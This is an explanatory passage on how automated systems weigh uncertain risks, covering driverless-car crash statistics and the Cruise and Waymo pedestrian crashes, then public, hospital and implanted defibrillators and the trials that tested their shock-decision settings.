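Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of death rates, so it does not publish a separate one. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for human driving in the United States in 2022. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce roughly three to four deaths, which supports Waymo's explanation.

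If a driverless fleet drove about 270 million miles with no deaths, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would extend to 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. A single death would raise the upper limit to 2.05. A fleet whose true death rate was 80% below the human rate would need to drive about 750 million miles to have a good chance of showing that it is safer.

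The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for slow city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. A proper comparison would use fatal crashes on the same kinds of street.

Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths too, because speeding and drunk driving cause many of both. But a low injury rate would not rule out a rare fault in a fleet that usually kills the people it injures.

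### San Francisco, October 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, had a fault of this kind. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane, which braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

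In its recall filing that November, Cruise said the car's collision detection software had misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car. The car therefore pulled over out of traffic, as it was designed to do after a side collision. This is usually sensible after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a lane blocks traffic and may be hit.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to study the crash, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout the movement. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as a person's legs or track them. The car stopped the second time because of a fault in the motion of its wheels, not because of the woman.

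The threshold rule suggests how the software should have handled its uncertainty. If moving a car with someone underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane unnecessarily, the car should stay where it is when the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. The chance is far higher than that when a pedestrian has just been in front of the car and the sensors can no longer find her. Even a 90% chance of a harmless side impact would not have justified moving. Choosing the most likely type of collision and applying the usual response ignores the smaller chance that someone is underneath.

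Unlike braking, pulling over was not a time-critical decision, because the car had already stopped and waiting a minute for a remote worker to look at the camera images would have done little harm. A human driver who felt the impact would almost certainly have known that something was under the car, and most would have got out to look. Here the machine probably did about as well as a person in the emergency itself and much worse immediately afterwards.

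Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after this kind of crash. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test drives could easily miss a fault that rare. At that rate, a fleet that drove as far as Waymo's had by June 2026 would have about three to 27 such collisions.

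The crash statistics rely on companies' own reports, which can be incomplete. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because regulators said the company had not told them about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report that omitted the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxi business that December.

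### Santa Monica, January 2026: what an attentive driver would have done

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the crash from video. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle, on the side away from the Waymo car, then crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her. She got up, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

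Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph.

Waymo's estimate of 14 mph is sensitive to small differences in timing. If the car and the simulated driver brake equally hard, at 8 m/s², the simulated driver hits the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 mph only because of braking about a quarter of a second later. A driver who reacted 0.1 seconds sooner than the simulated driver would have hit her at about 12 mph, and one who reacted 0.15 seconds later would hardly have slowed. Waymo gave no range for the estimate and did not publish the simulation with it.

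Even an exact estimate would apply only to a driver already in the same place at the same speed. Waymo did not name the model in its announcement, but if it was NIEON, it used the Waymo car's approach speed. Scanlon and colleagues explain that NIEON copies the car's behavior before the conflict so that the test measures only the emergency response. A careful person who saw children getting out of cars near a school might have been driving more slowly.

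The next table shows how much that could matter if the Waymo car took 0.2 seconds to begin braking, the human took a quarter of a second longer, and both were equally far from the girl when she appeared.

| Speed when she appears | Waymo hits her at | Attentive driver hits her at |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

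In this example, a person who approached at 12 mph would have done better than the Waymo car did at 17 mph, despite reacting more slowly. The calculation does not show what would have happened in Santa Monica, because a slower car would have reached the spot later, and the girl might have been somewhere else by then. It is also no evidence that most people would have driven at 12 mph.

The speed limit is part of the dispute. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is plausible, but the car had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. Its recorded speed in the 15 mph zone would show whether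 it was over the limit.

The official investigations cover more than the car's reaction time. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, whether it obeyed speed limits, and how it behaved after the impact. The NTSB's preliminary account, released in March, did not determine a probable cause.

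After the impact, the Waymo car stayed where it was, as the Cruise car should have done. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and only later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

A newer model could make the comparison fairer to a cautious driver. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a model developed with Delft University of Technology that can represent a driver who anticipates a danger and slows down before it appears. The simulated driver keeps predicting what others will do and makes a new plan when enough surprising evidence builds up. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) tested a model of this kind against data from real drivers in three situations: a car ahead braking suddenly, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car failing to give way at a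 junction. None of the situations involved a child hidden behind an SUV.

To use such a model for Santa Monica, researchers would need to know how fast attentive people drive past a queue of cars outside a school. They could measure this on the same street at the same time of day, then run the simulation for the whole range of speeds and reaction times. This would give the probability that a careful driver would have avoided the girl, which is more useful for judging the Waymo car than a single impact speed.

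## Defibrillators that decide whether to shock

A defibrillator is used only after the heart has stopped pumping, and its electric shock can restore a normal rhythm in some patients. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main chambers quiver instead of beating, and a shock can stop the quivering, letting a normal beat return. A shock can also end ventricular tachycardia, a very fast rhythm that may leave the patient without a pulse. It is useless in asystole, when the heart has no electrical activity, and in pulseless electrical activity, when the electrical signals look organised but the heart does not pump.

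Until the heart restarts, the patient depends on chest compressions. According to *Cardiac Arrest*, compressions by hand supply at best 30% of normal blood flow. Pressure collapses if the rescuer stops for even a few seconds, and takes several more compressions to rebuild. But compressions disturb the electrical signal, so most defibrillators need a pause to read the rhythm. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* puts this pause at 8 to 20 seconds. It also cites findings that each minute of delay before a needed shock lowers the chance of survival by 10–12% without compressions and by 3–4% with them.

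The pause for rhythm analysis is well worth it if the patient is in fibrillation, but in asystole it interrupts the only useful treatment the rescuer can give. The rescuer does not know which rhythm the patient has until the pause is over.

### How a public defibrillator classifies a rhythm

Automated external defibrillators (AEDs) hang on the walls of airports and shopping centres. The rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device records the heart's electrical activity through them, classifies the rhythm and announces whether to shock. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* distinguishes "automated" devices, which advise a shock and leave the operator to deliver it, from "automatic" ones, which deliver it themselves. Although the operator of an automated device can decline to shock, a bystander who cannot read a heart trace has no basis for disagreeing with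 the device's advice.

Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, give the American Heart Association's categories and the accuracy it recommends for each:

| Rhythm | Defining feature | Correct decision | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Signal larger than 200 microvolts | Shock | Over 90% |
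| Normal rhythm | Ordinary heartbeat | No shock | Over 99% |
| Other organised rhythms | More than 30 beats per minute | No shock | Over 95% |
| Asystole | Signal below 100 microvolts for over 4 seconds | No shock | Over 95% |

Ventricular tachycardia at 150 beats per minute or more also counts as shockable. Fibrillation with a signal of 100 to 200 microvolts is an intermediate case because it is hard to distinguish from asystole.

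The requirements allow ten times as many errors for fibrillation as for a normal rhythm, which makes sense under the threshold rule. A device that misses fibrillation usually analyses the rhythm again two minutes later, so with good compressions the patient loses perhaps 6–8% of their chance of survival. But a shock to a normally beating heart can itself cause fibrillation.

A smaller share of alarms are false with AEDs than with the takeoff detector in the first section, even though that detector was more accurate. Suppose an AED that barely meets the requirements analyses 1,000 collapsed people, half of them in fibrillation. It advises 450 correct shocks and 25 needless ones, so about 95% of its shocks are justified, compared with about 1% of the takeoff detector's alarms. The AED's share is higher because the rescuer has already done part of the detection by attaching the pads only to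 somebody who has collapsed and seems lifeless.

### Volunteers with and without a defibrillator

The Public Access Defibrillation trial, reported in *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues, 2004), tested whether ordinary people could save lives with these devices. The researchers randomly assigned 993 community units, such as shopping centres and apartment complexes, in 24 regions of North America to train volunteers in resuscitation (CPR) alone or in CPR and the use of an AED. More than 19,000 volunteers took part. The patients could not consent, so the trial relied on rules that allow emergency research without consent.

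In the units with AEDs, patients survived to leave hospital after 30 of 128 confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 15 of 107 in the other units. Nobody received an inappropriate shock.

The researchers compared the number of survivors instead of survival rates because having an AED could change which arrests got recorded. Volunteers with a device might report more events, for example, and an early recording of the rhythm makes a cardiac arrest easier to confirm. The AED units had twice as many survivors (95% confidence interval, 1.07 to 3.77 times as many), and their survival rate was about 1.7 times as high (23% compared with 14%). The interval is wide, so the trial is much better evidence that AEDs helped than that they doubled survival.

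Part of the benefit may also have come from the volunteers. The AED units trained about 11,000 people and the others about 8,400, and volunteers in the AED units were more likely to respond to an arrest. But the share of patients who got CPR from a bystander was nearly the same in both groups, while 44 patients in the AED units and two in the others got a shock before the ambulance crew could give one. Early shocks are therefore the most likely explanation for the benefit.

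The benefit appeared almost entirely in public places. Each group had only one survivor in residential buildings, where the volunteers had to fetch a shared device. About four in five cardiac arrests outside hospital happen at home, so Hallstrom and colleagues estimated that doubling survival in public places would save 2,000 to 4,000 more people a year in the United States.

### Lower survival in hospitals

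Meanwhile, hospitals had been buying more than 10,000 AEDs a year for their general wards, assuming the devices would work there too. Chan, Krumholz and colleagues (2010) tested this assumption in *Automated external defibrillators and survival after in-hospital cardiac arrest*, using a registry of 11,695 arrests at 204 US hospitals between 2000 and 2008. Staff used an AED in 4,515 of the arrests.

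| | With an AED | Without | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 16.3% survived | 19.3% | 0.85 (0.78–0.92) |
| Shockable rhythm | 38.4% | 39.8% | 1.00 (0.88–1.13) |
| Non-shockable rhythm | 10.4% | 15.4% | 0.74 (0.65–0.83) |

The devices seem to have made no difference to patients who needed a shock, and patients who didn't need one did worse with the devices. According to MDedge's *AHA*, a report from the American Heart Association's 2010 meeting, Chan thought this was probably because staff stopped compressions for up to 45 to 50 seconds while the device analysed the rhythm.

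### Why both results can hold

The two studies compared AEDs with different alternatives. Without an AED, a volunteer in a shopping centre can only give compressions and wait for the ambulance. A hospital has staff who can read the rhythm themselves and shock the patient with a manual defibrillator, so an AED adds much less there.

The patients also differed. In the AED units of the volunteer trial, 58% had a shockable rhythm when somebody first checked, compared with 18% in the hospitals. Let s be the share of patients with a shockable rhythm, G the survival that each of them gains from the device, and C the survival that each of the others loses through the pause. The device helps overall if

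s × G > (1 − s) × C

For the device to be worthwhile, G has to be at least about 0.7 times C when s is 58%, and about 4.6 times C when s is 18%. Chan and colleagues found that G was about zero, in which case the device wouldn't be worthwhile at any value of s.

C is probably smaller outside hospital as well, because patients there are less likely to survive in the first place. In *Initial cardiac rhythm and rhythm conversion*, a Danish study of recordings from public defibrillators, only 5% of patients with a non-shockable rhythm survived. A pause could lower their survival rate by five percentage points, the difference between the two groups in the hospitals, only if it killed everyone who would otherwise have survived.

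A recent randomised trial suggests that the benefit of a bystander's shock depends heavily on what would happen without it. In HeartRunner, researchers in the Copenhagen region randomly chose whether to alert nearby volunteers by smartphone for 2,060 emergency calls about suspected cardiac arrests. The European Society of Cardiology's *Activation of community first responders did not improve short-term survival after cardiac arrest* (2026) reports that where volunteers were three to nine minutes away, alerting them raised the share of patients shocked by a bystander from 6% to 14%. Thirty-day survival was 13% with the alert and 14% without it, and it did not improve where volunteers were closer, either.

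Fredrik Folke, who led the trial, pointed out that ambulances there arrive in about seven minutes, which leaves volunteers little time to make a difference. That cannot be the whole explanation, since ambulances in the American trial took less than six minutes on average. But the device in that trial was already in the building, and a third of patients got a shock from it or another non-ambulance device. If the alert led to eight extra early shocks per 100 patients, and each raised that patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, overall survival would rise by only 1.6 points, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

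### Confounding in the hospital study

The hospitals did not assign AEDs at random. Chan and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, and the pattern held when they compared patients on the same wards and when they matched patients by their likelihood of getting an AED. But these methods can correct only for what the registry recorded. Staff may have used an AED more often when the resuscitation team was far away or when nobody present could read a heart trace, and either could lower survival.

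The timing of AED use could produce the same result. Some patients revive after a minute of compressions, before anyone has attached an AED, and they count as patients treated without one. That would make the device look harmful even if it had no effect. An adjusted fall in survival of about a quarter would also be a large effect for a pause of less than a minute.

On the other hand, if AEDs had gone to the patients with the worst chances, survival should also have been lower among those with shockable rhythms. After adjustment, their survival was the same with or without AEDs, although a real benefit from quicker shocks could have offset such a bias. The study is good evidence that AEDs did not help on ordinary wards, and weaker evidence that they killed people. Chan called for randomised trials. In MJA InSight+'s *Hospital heart attack findings a shock* (2010), the cardiologist Peter Thompson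 sensibly distinguished critical care areas, whose trained staff do not need AEDs, from wards far from the resuscitation team.

More recent data suggest that the pauses may now be shorter. Moritz Nettinger and colleagues compared AEDs with manual defibrillators in five Danish hospitals between 2019 and 2024. Medical Dialogues' *Electrifying Insights* (2025) reports that staff using manual defibrillators paused 3.2 seconds less to analyse the rhythm and 7.9 seconds less around each shock, but recognised 78.4% of shockable rhythms, while the AEDs recognised all of them. *Manual vs. Automated Defibrillators?*, a summary from the researchers' own Research Center for Emergency Medicine, instead reports no difference in accuracy. If the first account is right, people were faster than the machine but missed more patients who needed a shock. Neither account reports survival rates.

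### Reading the rhythm during compressions

If a device could analyse the rhythm during compressions, patients who do not need a shock would not have their compressions interrupted for the check. The device could also check more often. AEDs normally analyse the rhythm every two minutes, but fibrillation often returns after a successful shock, and 82% of these relapses happen within the first minute.

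Didon and colleagues tested an algorithm that the Paris Fire Brigade used on 285 patients whose first rhythm was shockable. It works in two steps:

1. During compressions, the device analyses 16 seconds of signal. It can act on the result once a minute has passed since compressions resumed.
2. If the rhythm looks shockable, the device asks the rescuer to stop and analyses five seconds of clean signal before it advises a shock. Otherwise compressions continue for the full two minutes.

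The first step alone would be too unreliable, because it wrongly flagged 13.5% of asystole recordings and 4.8% of other non-shockable rhythms. The second step rejected all the false flags for asystole and 42 of the 45 others, which left an error rate of 0.3% for those other rhythms. The designers could make the first step sensitive because a false alarm there causes a pause of about ten seconds instead of a needless shock. Still, 28% of the patients whose rhythm the device analysed during compressions had at least one needless pause.

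Requiring both steps to agree also increases the number of missed cases. The first step detected 92.9% of fibrillation and the second confirmed 98.4% of those cases, so the sequence detected 91.4%. Most of the missed cases would have to wait for the next scheduled analysis.

These figures measure how well the algorithm classifies heart rhythms. Some of the researchers work for Schiller, which makes the device. ILCOR's *BLS 2211 Rhythm analysis during compressions ETD*, an evidence table from the international committee that reviews resuscitation research, reports no difference in survival to hospital discharge between patients treated with the new algorithm and 285 patients treated without it in 2017. ILCOR's *Rhythm analysis during compressions* rates the certainty of the survival evidence as very low. The comparison included few patients, and the groups were treated four years apart, so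 it could have missed a real benefit or harm.

Machine learning is at an earlier stage. Researchers have trained many neural networks to recognise rhythms during compressions, or to remove the disturbance from the signal before an ordinary program classifies it. In 2024 Didon and colleagues knew of no evidence that any AED used one. Researchers can count such a network's errors on stored recordings, but they cannot learn from a recording whether the patient would have lived if the network had been used. The Paris results show that a program can classify rhythms well without any detectable effect on survival. *Rethinking the 2-minute rule in adult basic life support cardiopulmonary resuscitation* proposes analysing the rhythm continuously and giving a shock as soon as fibrillation returns, which would mean retraining emergency crews.

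### Implanted defibrillators

Some people have such a high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm that doctors implant a defibrillator in the chest, with a wire into the heart. It monitors every heartbeat and acts by itself. The patient agrees to the operation, but nobody approves each shock, and the patient may be fully conscious when it comes.

The device starts treatment when the heart rate stays above a programmed limit for a programmed time. It may first try pacing, a burst of small electrical pulses that can interrupt a fast rhythm, and then give a shock. But a fast rhythm isn't always dangerous. It can start in the upper chambers of the heart, which usually doesn't require a shock, or it can be a ventricular tachycardia that would soon stop by itself.

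Doctors originally set these devices to act quickly at fairly low heart rates because they believed any delay risked sudden death. This caused many needless shocks. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that patients who received inappropriate shocks in MADIT II, an earlier trial of implanted defibrillators, had twice the risk of death. The shocks may have weakened the heart muscle or set off new dangerous rhythms. But a failing heart is more likely to develop the fast rhythms that trigger needless shocks, so the shocks could have been a sign of worsening disease.

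### MADIT-RIT: three settings for the same machine

The MADIT-RIT trial, which Arthur Moss presented in 2012, avoided this problem by randomly assigning the settings. It divided 1,500 patients into three groups, whose devices waited for different times before starting treatment:

| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
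| 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |

The high-rate setting made the device less sensitive, and the delayed setting mainly made it slower. Treatment was inappropriate if the device shocked or paced the heart for a rhythm that was not a dangerous ventricular one. Over an average of 1.4 years, the rate of first inappropriate treatments was 79% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one, and 76% lower with the delayed setting.

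The death rate from all causes was also 55% lower with the high-rate setting (95% confidence interval, 15% to 76% lower). With the delayed setting it was 44% lower, but the interval ran from 70% lower to 2% higher, so chance could explain that result.

A hypothetical example shows how a slower device can save lives. Suppose 1,000 episodes begin at 170 to 199 beats per minute, and only the 150 that will last more than a minute need treatment. Treatment kills one patient in 200, and waiting a minute kills one in 100 of those who need treatment. A device that acts immediately treats all 1,000 episodes, and five patients die. A device that waits a minute treats about 150, and about two patients die, on average 0.75 from treatment and 1.5 from the delay.

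Waiting gives the defibrillator better evidence about whether a shock is needed, as late activation does for the F-16's recovery system, because a harmless episode often ends during the wait. The risk of waiting depends on the heart rate. At 180 beats per minute, the heart usually still pumps enough blood to keep the patient alive for a while, but at 250 it may pump hardly any, and few such episodes are harmless. The delayed setting therefore waited a minute at 180 beats per minute and only 2.5 seconds at 250.

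The reduction in deaths is less certain than the reduction in needless treatment, because the trial's main purpose was to measure inappropriate treatment and few patients died. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the mortality result hypothesis-generating. It notes that appropriate treatments fell without any increase in harm, which suggests that many of the slower ventricular tachycardias would have stopped by themselves. The summary also raises the possibility that pacing, which doctors had regarded as the gentle option, contributed to the deaths. The original analysis had not settled why deaths fell, so Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues later investigated the question in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*.

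Boston Scientific, which makes implanted defibrillators, paid for the trial. This is less concerning than usual because all three groups had the same kind of device and the result was evidence against the way doctors had been using it.

Another randomised trial, ADVANCE III, tested only the delay. The standard setting required 18 of the last 24 heartbeats to be fast, which takes at least 5.4 seconds at 200 beats per minute. The longer setting required 30 of the last 40, which takes at least 9 seconds at the same rate. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the longer setting reduced inappropriate shocks without causing more patients to faint. Deaths did not differ significantly, so the trial supports waiting to avoid needless shocks but does not confirm that waiting saves lives. The few extra seconds were also a much smaller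 change than those in MADIT-RIT.

Some doctors have made the devices even less sensitive. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only heart rates above 220 beats per minute. Untreated fast rhythms caused symptoms in 1.9% of them, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting. The registry had no comparison group, so it cannot show that 220 is a better limit than 200.

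In an editorial on MADIT-RIT quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic advised doctors to wait for certainty before treating. He expected this to improve overall survival, even though devices would miss some important arrhythmias. His advice applies to patients whose hearts are still pumping, whereas a public AED is used on someone who has already collapsed. In the Las Vegas casino study described in *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 74% of patients survived if they were shocked within three minutes of a witnessed collapse, compared with 49% if they were shocked later.

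### Who chooses the setting

Changing the setting does not require a new device. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* points out that many more patients have devices programmed before the new evidence than receive new devices each year. The devices programmed earlier will keep acting too soon until somebody changes their settings.

Doctors can also set the limits for each patient, which the makers of a public AED cannot do for a stranger. A patient who dreads shocks could reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of a missed arrhythmia, and there is time to discuss that choice at the clinic.

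*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* suggests that patients could one day use a phone app to confirm or postpone treatment, bringing consent closer to the moment of treatment. With modern settings, though, only about 7% of patients receive an inappropriate shock within four years. The device would need a safe default for patients who do not answer, because they may have fainted or left the phone in another room. A frightened patient might also postpone a needed shock. The app would be most useful for slower rhythms, where MADIT-RIT's delayed setting already allowed a minute before treatment.
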